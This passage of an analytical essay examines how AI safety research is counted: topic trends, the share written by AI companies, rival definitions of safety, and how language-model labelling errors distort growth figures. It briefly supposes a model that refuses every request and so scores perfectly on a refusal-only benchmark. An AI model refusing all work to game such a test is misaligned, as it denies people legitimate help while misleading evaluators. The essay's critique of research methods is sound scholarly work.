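For topics, yearly figures are already available. Work on understanding models, mostly interpretability, fell from 55.9% of safety papers in 2020 to 32.5% in 2025. The topics concerned with attacking, testing and constraining models rose from 18% to 60%. Agent foundations fell from 17.6% to 0.6%, because other safety research grew so much faster. The number of agent-foundations papers hardly changed:

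| Period | Safety papers | Agent-foundations papers | Share | Agent-foundations papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 34 | 6 | 17.6% | 6 |
| 2021–2024 | 866 | about 23 | about 2.7% | about 6 |
| 2025 | 1,282 | about 8 | 0.6% | about 8 |

(The numbers for agent foundations follow from the yearly shares and the six-year total of 37.)

In 2020, there were about six papers on agent foundations and about six on attacking, testing or constraining models. By 2025, the second number had risen to about 770.

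Agent foundations fell from about 0.09% of all accepted papers in 2020 to 0.04% in 2025, a drop of a little over half, because the conferences nearly tripled in size while the topic hardly grew. Its share of safety papers fell by 97%, but that figure also reflects the boom in other safety research.

The 2020 starting figure is also uncertain because it is based on only 34 safety papers, so each paper accounts for about three percentage points. Silva and Oduro mark shares as unstable for any year with fewer than 50 papers. The two models agreed on a paper's topic group 85% of the time, so one or two of the six papers could easily belong in another group. The count also omits theoretical work that appears only on the Alignment Forum.

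Even a perfect count of agent-foundations papers would not show how much of the literature is theoretical. If none of the 37 agent-foundations papers and none of the 28 governance papers had automated metrics, about 70 of the 135 papers without metrics would still come from other topics, such as interpretability or scalable oversight. Some of those 70 may be proofs and others studies of people, but the published figures don't separate them.

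Counts for small topics also depend on the list of labels. Silva and Oduro found 11 papers on dangerous-capability evaluations at ten conferences, while the tracker lists 55 at only three. Part of the difference is that the tracker includes papers from 2026. It also has no separate label for general evaluations of harm and trustworthiness, to which Silva and Oduro assigned 91 papers, so some of those might be among the tracker's 55.

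### What "empirical" leaves open

The automated-metrics label shows only that researchers measured something, not that they measured the right thing or measured it well. For example, a model that refuses every request would get a perfect score on a test that counts only refusals of harmful requests, even though it would be useless and not well aligned.

Construct validity is psychologists' term for how well a test measures what it is supposed to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) used 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language model benchmarks, and found problems with definitions, tasks and scoring that weaken the conclusions people draw from the results. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in evaluating language models, only 16% of the articles that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare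 results. In addition, 27% of the benchmarks relied at least partly on convenience sampling, which means choosing test items because they are easy to get.

These percentages describe articles about benchmarks of all kinds, so they don't measure how many safety papers have the same faults. But safety researchers often rely on such benchmarks, and the benchmarks' weaknesses carry over to their papers.

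Kim and colleagues found that a language model used to grade answers tends to overrate models less accurate than itself, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have made the same mistake. The effect was especially strong when both models came from the same company. Silva and Oduro have a label for evidence graded this way but don't report what share of papers received it, so we don't know how often safety papers depend on this kind of grading.

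### Ten papers and no independent check

Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, looked for evidence of outside confirmation in ten alignment papers. Four were on training models with human feedback, three on red-teaming and safety evaluation, two on interpretability and one on robustness. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external red-team study of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations in some detail.

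Ten papers are too few to show much about the whole field. None of the ten in Navaie's sample had an independent check, and Navaie gives a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 27.8% for the share of papers that do. This is a Wilson interval, whose upper end is about 3.84 / (n + 3.84) when none of the n sampled papers has such a check. If a fifth of all alignment papers had one, a random sample of ten would still contain none about 11% of the time, so the interval doesn't establish that independent checks can't be common, as Navaie argues it does.

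The interval is also valid only if the sample is random and the labels are correct. Navaie labelled the papers alone and doesn't say whether the ten were drawn at random. The mix of topics can greatly change the results. All four papers on red-teaming and robustness reported worst-case or adversarial results, and none of the other six did, so the 40% reported for that practice is just the share of the sample that came from those two areas. If three interpretability papers had replaced the three on red-teaming, the figure would probably have been about 10%.

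The test for independent checks is also hard to pass, because a paper can only cite checks that happened before it came out. If another team repeats the experiment a year later, the original paper still fails. A fairer measure of how often the field checks its results would also search for later replications.

Navaie separately scored eight influential alignment papers, which were not a random sample either, on a scale from 0 to 2. For independent verification, a score of 1 meant strong checks by the researchers themselves but none by outsiders. The average verification score was 0 for red-teaming, 0.75 for human feedback, and 1 for both interpretability and robustness. These averages don't match Navaie's statement that verification scored near zero in every group. They fit better with a field in which researchers often test their own results carefully but outsiders seldom do so before publication.

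None of the ten pilot papers came from a theoretical area, so the pilot can't show whether theorists check each other's proofs more often. Navaie is working on a sample of at least 30 papers, with a second person to label them. If none of 30 papers had an independent check, the upper end of the interval would fall to about 11%.

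## How much of the work comes from AI companies

AI companies wrote several of the best-known alignment papers, but published figures for their share of safety research range from about 5% to 37%. These figures don't contradict each other, because they are based on different sets of companies, different comparison groups, and different rules for papers whose authors work in more than one place.

### Dividing the credit for a paper

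Suppose five people write a paper on training language models. The first author is a doctoral student at a university, the next three work at an AI company, and the last is the student's supervisor. Whether this paper counts as company work depends on the rule used to assign credit.

| Rule | Company's credit | University's credit |
|---|---|---|
| Any author | 1 | 1 |
| First author | 0 | 1 |
| Leading organisation | 0 or 1 | 1 or 0 |
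| Fractional counting by author | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Counting a paper for every institution with an author on it gives both institutions credit for a full paper. This works well for counting the papers a company contributed to, but the credits add up to more than the number of papers. The first-author rule gives all the credit to the university. In machine learning the first author has usually done most of the work, but here the rule ignores three of the five authors and any computing power the company supplied.

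To credit the leading organisation, someone has to judge who ran the project. The company might well get the credit if the student did the work as an intern on a project the company designed, but the university would get it if the company's researchers only gave advice.

On a paper with five authors, fractional counting gives each author a fifth of the credit, including one who only commented on a draft. Riedel and Deibel's version split the credit equally between organisations, so if the five came from two organisations, each organisation would get half.

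Some authors also have two affiliations. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) assigned each author to only one, with preference for institutions in the study. If the student had listed the company as a second affiliation and her university wasn't in the study, the company's credit would have risen from 0.6 to 0.8.

Another option is to leave such papers out. *List of AI safety papers from companies, 2023–2024* mostly ignores collaborations with outside researchers, which its compiler called "pretty bad". The example paper would then not be counted at all, even though three company employees worked on it.

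### How often companies lead

The conference tracker counted papers both by lead organisation and by every affiliated organisation. It searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for names on a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders. A language model then classified each match as an affiliation, an acknowledgement or only a mention, and picked the organisation that seemed to have led the work.

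Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers and led 42 of them, so someone else led about 60%. Only MATS, a fellowship programme, and Mila, a research institute in Montreal, led more papers, with 48 and 46 respectively. OpenAI appears on 74 papers and Anthropic on 51.

That ranking is a little unfair to the companies. One Google DeepMind author among university researchers did not make the company a paper's leader, whereas a fellowship programme could count as the leader even if it appeared only in the acknowledgements. The tracker's creators were also deliberately lax about crediting organisations that aren't companies, so Mila was credited with some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored.

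Counting any affiliation, the three companies' combined share is roughly 5% to 10% of papers. They appear on 232 papers (about 10%) if no paper had authors from more than one of them, and on only 107 (about 5%) if every OpenAI and Anthropic paper also had a Google DeepMind author, which is very unlikely. The tracker's creators think they missed around a tenth of affiliations, which would raise the top of the range to about 11%. Other companies, such as Meta and Microsoft, would add to this, but the tracker's write-up gives no totals for them.

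### Five companies and six universities

Strauss and colleagues reached much higher figures by comparing companies with a small group of universities. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Washington.

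| Papers counted | Companies | Universities | Companies' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety and reliability, fractional | 255 | 438 | 37% |
| Other generative AI, fractional | 1,272 | 3,140 | 29% |
| Safety and reliability, whole papers | 383 | 795 | 33% |
| Other generative AI, whole papers | 2,157 | 6,104 | 26% |

(The shares are calculated from the counts.)

Strauss and colleagues call the second and fourth rows "All Generative AI", but those rows must exclude the safety papers, because the four whole-paper counts add up to exactly 9,439. With the safety papers included, the companies' fractional share of all generative AI research is 30%.

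By either way of counting, the companies account for a larger share of safety papers than of other papers. Safety makes up about 17% of their output, compared with 12% at the universities. This is some evidence that the companies publish relatively more on safety, but they may simply publish less of their other research, because they have the most reason to withhold papers that would help a competitor build a better model.

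Fractional counting raises the companies' share from 33% to 37%, even though companies often join papers that someone else leads, because the universities shared more of their credit with outsiders. After the adjustment, the companies kept 67% of their whole-paper count, compared with 55% for the universities.

### Why 37% is not a share of the world's research

Strauss and colleagues chose the universities for their significant contributions to research, and the companies because they dominate the industry. These choices are reasonable for comparing leading institutions, but the companies' 37% is a share of the eleven institutions' output, so it depends on how many universities are included. Adding six more universities with the same combined output as the original six would have lowered the companies' share to about 23%.

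All six universities in the comparison are American. The comparison includes Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, which the Emerging Technology Observatory named in its 2025 report as the biggest producers of safety articles. It leaves out Tsinghua University in Beijing, which came fifth, as well as government institutes and the non-profits that do much of the work on agent foundations.

The fractional counts for the eleven institutions add up to 693 papers, out of 1,178. If the 1,178 papers are all different, the five companies get 22% of the credit, the six universities get 37%, and authors elsewhere get 41%. Papers with no author at any of the eleven institutions aren't counted.

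The search rules also treated companies and universities differently. For most institutions, a paper's title or abstract had to contain a term such as "language model", "GPT" or "transformer". A proof about idealised agents would usually fail that test. For Anthropic and OpenAI, the search included all the research on their websites, even blog posts, except items such as product promotions and posts that duplicated papers. This probably raises the companies' share a little. But Strauss and colleagues didn't collect papers from Meta's website, so they expected to have underestimated the companies' influence.

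Google accounts for 969 of the companies' 1,527 generative AI papers by fractional count, while OpenAI has 64 and Anthropic 62. The figure for "Google DeepMind" includes the rest of Google, so counting only DeepMind's papers would make the companies' total smaller.

### Papers and citations

The companies published 30% of the generative AI papers but received 60% of the citations (119,845, compared with 78,858 for the universities). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also each had more citations for their safety research than any of the six universities.

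Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had about 4.5 times the odds of being among the most cited 1%, even after allowing for the type of safety research. But company papers often describe models that many other researchers use, and those researchers may cite them for that reason alone. Strauss and colleagues also note that companies often refine ideas that came from universities, so citations don't show who did the original work.

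A few papers can also change the citation totals a lot. OpenAI's paper on training language models to follow instructions had about 13,000 citations, but the collection seems to contain only an earlier version with no citation count. Including the full paper would have added one paper to OpenAI's output and raised its citation total from 17,709 to over 30,000.

### What the companies published from 2022 to mid-2024

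Companies and universities also tend to publish on different topics. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, placing each in the category that fitted it best. They included technical work on developing AI systems that are unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or enable large-scale misuse. They wanted to help funders avoid paying for research that companies would do anyway.

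| Category | What it covers | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | Better ways to train models on people's judgements | 31 |
| Mechanistic interpretability | Turning a network's internal numbers into concepts people understand | 19 |
| Robustness | Performing acceptably on unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Safety evaluations | Testing for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | Measuring and reducing attempts to gain power | 3 |
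| Honest AI | Getting models to report what they believe | 3 |
| Safety by design | Building systems that are safer from the start | 2 |
| Unlearning | Removing dangerous knowledge from a model | 2 |
| Model organisms of misalignment | Building misbehaving models to study | 1 |
| Multi-agent safety | Risks from AI systems that interact | 0 |
| Controlling untrusted AIs | Limiting the harm a misaligned model can do | 0 |

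The first four categories contain 69 of the 80 papers. Delaney and colleagues included the two categories with no company papers because these came from research agendas and work by academics and non-profits.

The safety by design category includes agent foundations and attempts to build AI systems with formal proofs of safety. One of the two papers in this category was *Discovering Agents*, which is part of the effort to define concepts such as agency precisely. If only this category counted as theory, about 3% of the companies' papers would be theoretical.

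The true share may be higher, because other categories can include theory. The Honest AI category, for example, covers work on eliciting a model's hidden knowledge, some of which Delaney and colleagues call very theoretical.

Delaney and colleagues also considered what companies stand to gain from each kind of research through reputation, regulation and more useful products. They judged the incentives strong for training on human feedback, because it quickly makes chatbots more helpful. They judged them weak for safety by design, which is slow, foundational work that might require a move away from current methods. They expected companies to keep neglecting safety by design, along with model organisms and multi-agent safety. If they are right, the field would tend to become more empirical as companies do a larger share of the research, although nobody has measured this effect.

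Non-profits were not certain to make up the difference. According to the same report, MIRI had recently moved away from agent foundations because it had become pessimistic about getting significant results in time.

Strauss and colleagues define safety to include bias and harms from products already in use. They found that the companies concentrated on alignment and on testing models, and that research on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities.

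They also searched all the generative AI papers for terms related to particular risks. Companies accounted for about 46% of the eleven institutions' fractional output among papers that matched terms for factual and coding errors, but only 15% for medical terms and 13% for misinformation. Some searches matched very few papers; the one for behavioural risks, such as flattery and persuasion, found only 6 from companies and 16 from universities.

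Strauss and colleagues conclude from results like these that companies severely neglect the risks of AI systems in use. By their count, 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers cover the high-risk areas they searched for. Both shares are low and only two percentage points apart, so if the keywords capture these areas well, most of the neglect isn't specific to companies. University researchers may have a different reason for neglecting these areas, since they can't see the companies' records of how people use their systems.

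### What the company counts leave out

Delaney and colleagues counted a paper if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author listed the company as an affiliation. They read through the websites by hand and searched arXiv for papers with certain safety terms in the title. They could easily have missed a paper with an unusual title and no link on the website.

Coding errors also affected the search. According to IAPS, the institute that published the report, the first version had only 61 papers. Fixing the code increased the total by nearly a third.

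A reader who knew Google DeepMind's interpretability research commented on *IAPS*, a forum post about the results, and estimated that the list missed about half of that research. Delaney and colleagues replied that neither of their searches had found most of the missing papers. They didn't add the papers, because correcting only one company's list would have been inconsistent.

This omission probably matters more for comparing companies than for the overall mix of topics. Anthropic wrote at least 12 of the 19 interpretability papers, so Google DeepMind wrote at most seven. If it wrote seven, doubling its count to 14 would raise interpretability's share from 24% to about 30%, but it would also put Google DeepMind ahead of Anthropic's 12.

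Anthropic's lead also comes partly from differences in what the companies call a paper. Delaney and colleagues counted Anthropic's informal "Circuits Updates" because its website listed them as papers. The reader said that Google DeepMind had blog posts of a similar standard, but these weren't counted because the company didn't call them papers.

The zero for multi-agent safety is misleading too. Google DeepMind developed Melting Pot, a set of tests for how well AI agents cooperate, and has a team for game theory and multi-agent research. The search missed its papers on the subject because, among other reasons, some titles lacked the right keywords and some first authors worked elsewhere.

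A bigger problem is that companies never release some of their research, perhaps to keep an advantage over competitors, deny information to foreign governments, or avoid the effort of writing a paper. Delaney and colleagues think this affects some topics more than others. A paper on defending a chatbot against attacks could help the attackers, whereas a paper on interpretability is fairly harmless to publish. The count of ten robustness papers therefore probably understates the companies' work more than the count of 19 interpretability papers does.

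These figures cover only papers from companies, so they can't show what share of the field companies produce. One reader of the forum post thought the total was tiny compared with what appeared on arXiv over the same period, and wouldn't have been surprised to find more than 90 outside papers on unlearning alone. That reader was guessing, and used a looser definition of safety research than the count did. Another reader objected to counting papers at all, but thought the total research outside companies looked competitive with the research inside them.

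### Whether the company share has changed

No published series gives the companies' share of safety papers for each year. Strauss and colleagues present yearly results only in charts, which break down all generative AI research by institution and safety research by topic. They say corporate concentration is growing but report no yearly shares that would show it.

Strauss and colleagues saw signs that published generative AI research fell between 2023 and 2024. The drop was steepest at Google DeepMind, but Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and the University of Washington also had notable declines. The researchers cite press reports that Google DeepMind was holding back research for competitive reasons, and point to its shift from pure research to commercial products. Delays in adding new papers to the index could have lowered the 2024 figures for everyone, but wouldn't explain why Google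 DeepMind's fell the most.

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke used a language model to estimate which publications were about safety, based on the titles of 59 OpenAI blog posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers published up to 2025. Over time, the safety share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell clearly at Anthropic.

But a commenter pointed out that Anthropic publishes many of its safety posts on a separate alignment site, which Finke hadn't included. If Anthropic had moved safety posts there over time, the safety share of its output would appear to fall even if it was doing as much safety research as before. Another commenter objected that companies rarely publish the research that makes their leading models more capable. A company that stopped publishing that research would appear to become more focused on safety. These trends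 also describe only how much of each company's own output is safety research, which can rise while the company's share of the whole field falls.

The conference tracker provides the longest series on the organisations behind safety papers, but it doesn't separate companies from other organisations. In 2019, 5 of the 9 safety papers (56%) had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the tracker's list. In 2026, 150 of the 954 safety papers with available full text had such a link (16%). If the 45 papers without available text were all linked too, the share would be about 20%.

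The list includes companies, non-profits, fellowship programmes and funders, so this fall doesn't mean the company share fell. Suppose companies produced one of the five linked papers in 2019 and 120 of the 150 in 2026. Their share would have risen from 11% of all nine papers in 2019 to 13% of all papers in 2026, while the share for the whole group fell by about 40 percentage points.

A university paper also counts as part of the group if its acknowledgements name a funder. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, is acknowledged in 120 papers, the Long-Term Future Fund in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8. The series would change if these funders made more or fewer grants, or if researchers thanked them more or less often, even if what companies published stayed the same.

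The 2019 share is based on only nine papers. Since then, papers with a link to the list have increased from 5 to 150, and papers without one from 4 to 804. Some of those 804 may have links that the search missed, and others may come from companies that the tracker's creators didn't consider safety organisations.

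## How the definition of safety changes the result

All the shares in the earlier sections depend on which papers count as safety research. Silva and Oduro checked how much the definition matters by comparing their labels with those of Roytburg and Miller, who had classified papers from many of the same conferences under a broader definition. The two pairs mostly agreed about ethics papers but disagreed about most of the safety papers.

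### Keywords, then a language model

To find out how often safety and ethics researchers work together, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from the 2020 to 2025 proceedings of twelve conferences, including workshop papers, demonstrations and tutorials. About half the papers came from language processing conferences. None came from NeurIPS 2025 or ICML 2025, because the index they used didn't yet include those proceedings.

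They drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of the two fields, though the lists in their appendix have only about 80 terms each. The safety terms include "reward hacking", "interpretability" and "distributional shift" (a change in conditions after training). In a test on 225 hand-labelled papers, the safety keywords found 68 of the 75 safety papers (91%), but with a false-positive rate of 41%. The 91% is probably too high, because the safety papers in the test came from the same surveys as the keywords.

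A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, then used the title and abstract of each paper that matched a keyword to classify its main contribution as safety, ethics or neither. This cut the collection from 11,831 papers to 6,442. Two people checked 120 of the classifications and agreed with 91% and 94% of them. They agreed with each other on 111 of the 120, or 92.5%. Roytburg and Miller report that figure as Cohen's kappa, but it is the raw agreement rate, so the real kappa must be lower. The check covered only papers that had passed the keyword search, so it doesn't show how many relevant papers used none of the keywords.

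Among papers that matched a keyword, the language model accepted 98% of those from ICLR, 90% from ICML, 53% from NeurIPS and 35% from the language conferences. ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS publish similar work, so the keyword search may not have worked the same way on all three. I wouldn't use these data to compare the amount of safety research at different conferences.

The main finding was about co-authorship: 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same field, either safety or ethics.

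### The same papers under two definitions

Silva and Oduro matched 4,317 of these papers to their own collection by title, conference and year. That was 79% of the papers from conferences both studies covered. They then looked up the class their model had given each paper in its first pass.

| Roytburg and Miller's category | Papers | Safety | Reliability and explanation | General machine learning | Ethics |
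|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 1,882 | 27.3% | 31.0% | 32.1% | 9.6% |
| Explainability | 344 | 19.2% | 44.5% | 18.0% | 18.3% |
| Ethics | 2,091 | 4.7% | 4.5% | 9.6% | 81.1% |

(The last four columns give Silva and Oduro's classes.)

Only about 514 of the 1,882 safety papers still count under the narrower definition. This count comes before the second pass, in which Silva and Oduro dropped 31% of all their safety candidates because safety was only a minor part of the paper. If they dropped the same share of these 514, about 350 would remain, or fewer than one in five of the 1,882.

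The papers that move to reliability are mostly about robustness, verification, explanation and estimates of a model's uncertainty. Those that move to general machine learning often use safety terms in another sense. In conservative reinforcement learning, for example, an agent that learns from recorded data avoids actions that are rare or missing in that data, but the aim of this caution may only be a higher score.

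Silva and Oduro suggest that readers who prefer a broader definition of safety include the reliability class. That would raise agreement on the 1,882 papers from 27% to 58%, so the different treatment of reliability can't explain the whole gap. Silva and Oduro classed about 604 of the papers as general machine learning. Nobody has reported reading a sample of these to see how many Roytburg and Miller wrongly included and how many Silva and Oduro wrongly left out.

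The broader definition also missed many papers that qualify under the narrower one. The matched set contains only about 680 of Silva and Oduro's 3,172 safety candidates, so about 2,490 are missing. NeurIPS 2025 and ICML 2025 had 8,616 papers in total, and if a tenth were safety candidates, they would account for about 860 of the missing papers. Papers that Silva and Oduro failed to match could account for another 1,129 at most. That leaves about 500 that the broader definition missed, and the real number is probably much higher because the unmatched papers are unlikely to all be about safety.

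Many of the missing papers may have contained none of the keywords. For instance, the published list has no term for preference optimisation, a common way to train chatbots on people's choices between answers. Even a broad definition of safety can't add papers that the search missed, because the person or model applying it sees only the search results.

### The case for each definition

Silva and Oduro took their definition of safety from the frameworks in which AI companies set out which risks would require them to act. They think this definition leaves out serious harms, and they used it to measure what it leaves out. They also had good reason to keep reliability separate, because better models tend to make fewer mistakes of every kind, and counting any gain in reliability as safety research would include a lot of ordinary work on improving models.

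The broader definition has a longer history in technical research. Roytburg and Miller trace much of the field's agenda to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that listed five problems, including robustness to distributional shift. A medical system that fails on scans from a new hospital can injure patients even if its makers never considered misaligned superintelligence. A broad definition also suits a study of collaboration because the co-authorship network leaves out anyone with a single paper. A researcher with one paper on robustness and one on alignment would be excluded if only the alignment paper counted.

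The Emerging Technology Observatory, whose definition is broader still, accepts that there is no objective definition of AI safety research and asks readers to treat its counts as estimates. The written rules of the three studies would probably give these results for four hypothetical papers:

| Paper | Roytburg and Miller | Silva and Oduro | Emerging Technology Observatory |
|---|---|---|---|
| A test of how well an image classifier resists altered inputs | Safety | Reliability | Safety |
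| A study of gender bias in hiring software | Ethics | Ethics | Safety |
| A method for learning from private data without revealing it | Ethics | Ethics | Not safety |
| A proposal for regulating the most capable AI systems | Ethics | Safety | Usually not safety |

None of the four counts as safety research under all three sets of rules.

Another option is to sort papers by where they come from. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,770 ethics papers with 1,780 safety papers. The ethics papers were all the papers from two conferences, AIES and FAccT, since 2018. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh knew of no peer-reviewed conference devoted only to safety, so they started with the 383 papers in their earlier review and added 1,397 from 35 organisations and a number of individual researchers. They screened the new papers by the same rules as before.

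In the papers reviewed, the ethics papers are mostly about injustice and harms that already exist, while the safety papers are mostly about anticipating risks from more capable systems. Both groups include concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance.

Sorting papers by source avoids arguments over keywords, but a paper's field then depends on where it was published. Silva and Oduro found 63 safety papers at three ethics conferences, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh would count any of those at AIES or FAccT as ethics. Work by academics with no link to the chosen organisations is also easy to miss, as it is with Riedel and Deibel's list. Unlike the conference counts, this collection can include theoretical papers that never went to a machine learning conference, because its organisations include MIRI and the Center on Long-Term Risk. It leaves out blog posts, and therefore most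 of what appears on the Alignment Forum.

### How a rule about topics can remove theory

Silva and Oduro classify learning theory, the mathematical study of what algorithms can learn from data, as general machine learning. This makes sense for most learning theory, which has no particular connection to safety, but some alignment research is also learning theory.

A paper might prove how many human choices between answers an algorithm needs before it reliably picks the ones people prefer. Its abstract would probably contain "human feedback", one of Roytburg and Miller's keywords, and their language model could well accept the paper because it is about getting a system to behave as intended. In the other study, the model might classify the paper as general machine learning because its result is a theorem about sample sizes. The paper would then be left out of the second pass, so it would not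 receive the label for formal theory or formal proof.

Silva and Oduro's first pass kept doubtful papers, which should save some like this one. But the second pass could still drop them, because theorists often state a problem in general terms and mention an application in one sentence. A team that tests defences against attacks on a chatbot is much less likely to leave the safety purpose unclear. Two papers equally relevant to alignment can therefore have different chances of being counted because their abstracts are worded differently.

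A small difference of this kind can noticeably change the measured balance. Imagine 100 alignment papers, of which 80 are experiments and 20 are proofs. If the rules remove 10% of the experiments and half of the proofs, 72 experiments and 10 proofs remain. The measured empirical share is then 88%, although the true share is 80%. Better method labels wouldn't correct this, because the error would remain even if all 82 papers were labeled correctly.

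We don't know how many proofs the rules removed. By Silva and Oduro's figures, at most about 135 of their 2,182 safety papers, or 6.2%, rest on proof or argument alone. If 60 of the 604 papers they placed in general machine learning were purely theoretical work on alignment, counting them as safety papers would raise that maximum to 8.7%. The 60 is a guess, but reading a random sample of the 604 would give a real estimate.

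A broader definition wouldn't necessarily raise the theoretical share. Adding the reliability class would bring in proofs that a network tolerates small changes to its input, and Roytburg and Miller's keywords include "formal verification" and "mathematical guarantees". But it would also add many experiments on image classifiers. Neither study gives method labels for these papers, so it's unclear which effect would be larger.

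The Emerging Technology Observatory's rules, which exclude a lot of theoretical work, come closest to selecting by method. Under its guidance, an article on specific methods for making AI systems follow utilitarian values would probably count as safety research, but one arguing that utilitarian ethics is better than a rival theory and that AI developers should use it probably wouldn't.

### Similar totals from two language models

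Silva and Oduro's study and the conference tracker used the same four classes and got very similar totals. Safety made up 6.4% of papers in 2025 in Silva and Oduro's study and 6.1% in the tracker, and 1.5% in 2023 in both. The two studies have too much in common for their agreement to be strong confirmation.

The tracker and Silva and Oduro's study cover mostly the same papers. For 2025, 61% of Silva and Oduro's collection came from the tracker's three conferences. All 17 of the tracker's subdomains also appear among Silva and Oduro's 19. One list may be based on the other, or both may come from the same source. If the shared definitions leave out an important kind of safety research, both counts will be too low but will still agree.

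The language models are also related, since the tracker used DeepSeek V4 Flash and Silva and Oduro used versions of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On one set of questions, Kim and colleagues found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 7 percentage points more often if they shared a developer, and about a further 8 points more often if they shared an architecture. Two of Meta's models, one apparently built on a close relative of the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time.

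Using a more powerful model for the second count might not help, because more accurate models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that this holds even after adjusting for their higher accuracy, and that using a different architecture may not be enough to make the mistakes more independent.

The match in 2025 is also partly a coincidence. Silva and Oduro excluded papers with only a minor interest in safety, which the tracker doesn't seem to do. Without that cutoff, their share would have been about 8%, higher than the tracker's.

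Even when two studies' totals really match, the studies may not have selected the same papers. Roytburg and Miller labelled 2,874 papers as purely about safety, which is 2.8% of their collection. Silva and Oduro's 2,182 papers are 3.1% of theirs. These percentages are similar, but among the matched papers, the two teams disagree about nearly three quarters of those that Roytburg and Miller called safety.

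### The disagreement over early topics

The two DeepSeek studies also differ on the main topic of the early safety papers. About 19 of the 34 safety papers from 2020 in Silva and Oduro's study were on interpretability and other work on understanding models. In the tracker, adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain from 2020 to 2022.

The choice of conferences could explain some of this. Silva and Oduro also covered AAAI and conferences on language and ethics, which supplied 47% of their papers for 2020. Researchers at the language conferences often study what language models have learned, so including them may have added many interpretability papers.

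But the choice of conferences could explain the whole disagreement only if the papers were distributed very unevenly. Silva and Oduro had about six papers in 2020 on attacking, testing or constraining models, so at most six were on adversarial robustness. For robustness to be the largest topic at the tracker's three conferences, no more than five of the 19 papers on understanding models could have come from those conferences, and the other 14 or more would have to come from the remaining ones. This is possible, but I doubt it is the full explanation.

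It seems at least as likely that the studies treated image classifiers differently. Silva and Oduro did not count robustness work on these classifiers as safety, and much of the research on adversarial inputs in 2020 was about them. If the tracker's model applied this rule less strictly, or had no such rule, it would have counted more of the early robustness papers as safety. The totals over all years fit this explanation. The tracker has 298 robustness papers from three conferences, while Silva and Oduro have 127 from ten, although the tracker's figure includes papers from 2026.

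The two collections share roughly 40,000 papers. Once both sets of labels are public, anyone could compare the labels on the shared papers to find out which explanation is right.

### How labelling mistakes change the growth rate

Even when two studies use the same definition, mistakes in applying it can distort a trend. The effect depends on recall and on the false-positive rate, which is the share of papers not about safety that the model wrongly selects:

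observed share = recall × true share + false-positive rate × (1 − true share)

Suppose recall is 90% and the false-positive rate is 0.5%. These numbers are only illustrative, because neither DeepSeek study reports such rates for its safety class. For a conference with 10,000 papers, they give the following results:

| True share | Safety papers | Correctly selected | Wrongly selected | Observed share |
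|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 50 | 45 | 50 | 0.95% |
| 6% | 600 | 540 | 47 | 5.9% |

The true share grew twelvefold, but the observed share grew only about sixfold because false positives add about half a percentage point to each year's share. This doubles the very small share in the earlier year and hardly changes the larger share in the later one. Missed papers don't affect the observed growth factor, because a constant recall of 90% lowers both years' shares in the same proportion.

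Silva and Oduro's data contain an example of this effect. They report that the share of papers passing the first stage was about 1.5 to 2 percentage points higher than the final share in every year. They take this as evidence that the upward trend doesn't depend on how lenient the first stage was, and both shares do rise by about six points. But the final share rose thirteenfold, from 0.5% to 6.4%, while the first-stage share rose fourfold, from about 2% to about 8%. It would be safer to report the rise in percentage points than as a multiple.

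The keyword search would have hidden almost all of the growth if its false-positive rate at conferences had been 41%, as it was in the test. With a recall of 91%, a true rise from 0.5% to 6% would then have looked like a rise from about 42% to 44%. The rate at conferences must have been much lower, since only 13% of NeurIPS papers matched any keyword. Perhaps many of the false positives in the test were ethics papers that contained a safety keyword.

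A study's lowest yearly share also limits how high its false-positive rate can be. The tracker labelled 9 of 2,701 papers as safety in 2019, so it can't have wrongly selected more than 0.33% of that year's papers. But if even 0.2% was the false-positive rate in every year, and recall was 90%, the tracker's 25-fold increase in safety's share from 2019 to 2026 would correspond to a true increase of about 60-fold.

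Mistakes can also exaggerate growth if the error rates change. Researchers may have become more likely to use the words "safety" or "alignment" in their abstracts, which would make safety papers easier for a model to recognise. If recall rose from 60% to 90% and there were no false positives, twelvefold growth would look eighteenfold. The false-positive rate may also have risen, because as language models became more common at these conferences, there were probably more papers that a labeller could mistake for safety research.

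False positives can also hide a change in methods. In the table, more than half of the papers selected in the first year aren't about safety, compared with 8% in the second. If the empirical share of real safety papers rose from 60% to 80% and all the wrongly selected papers were empirical, 77 of the 95 selected papers (81%) would be empirical in the first year and 479 of 587 (82%) in the second. The 20-point rise would look like almost no change. Reading the early papers by hand would remove most of this distortion and wouldn't take long, because Silva and Oduro have only 34 safety papers for 2020 and the tracker has 26.
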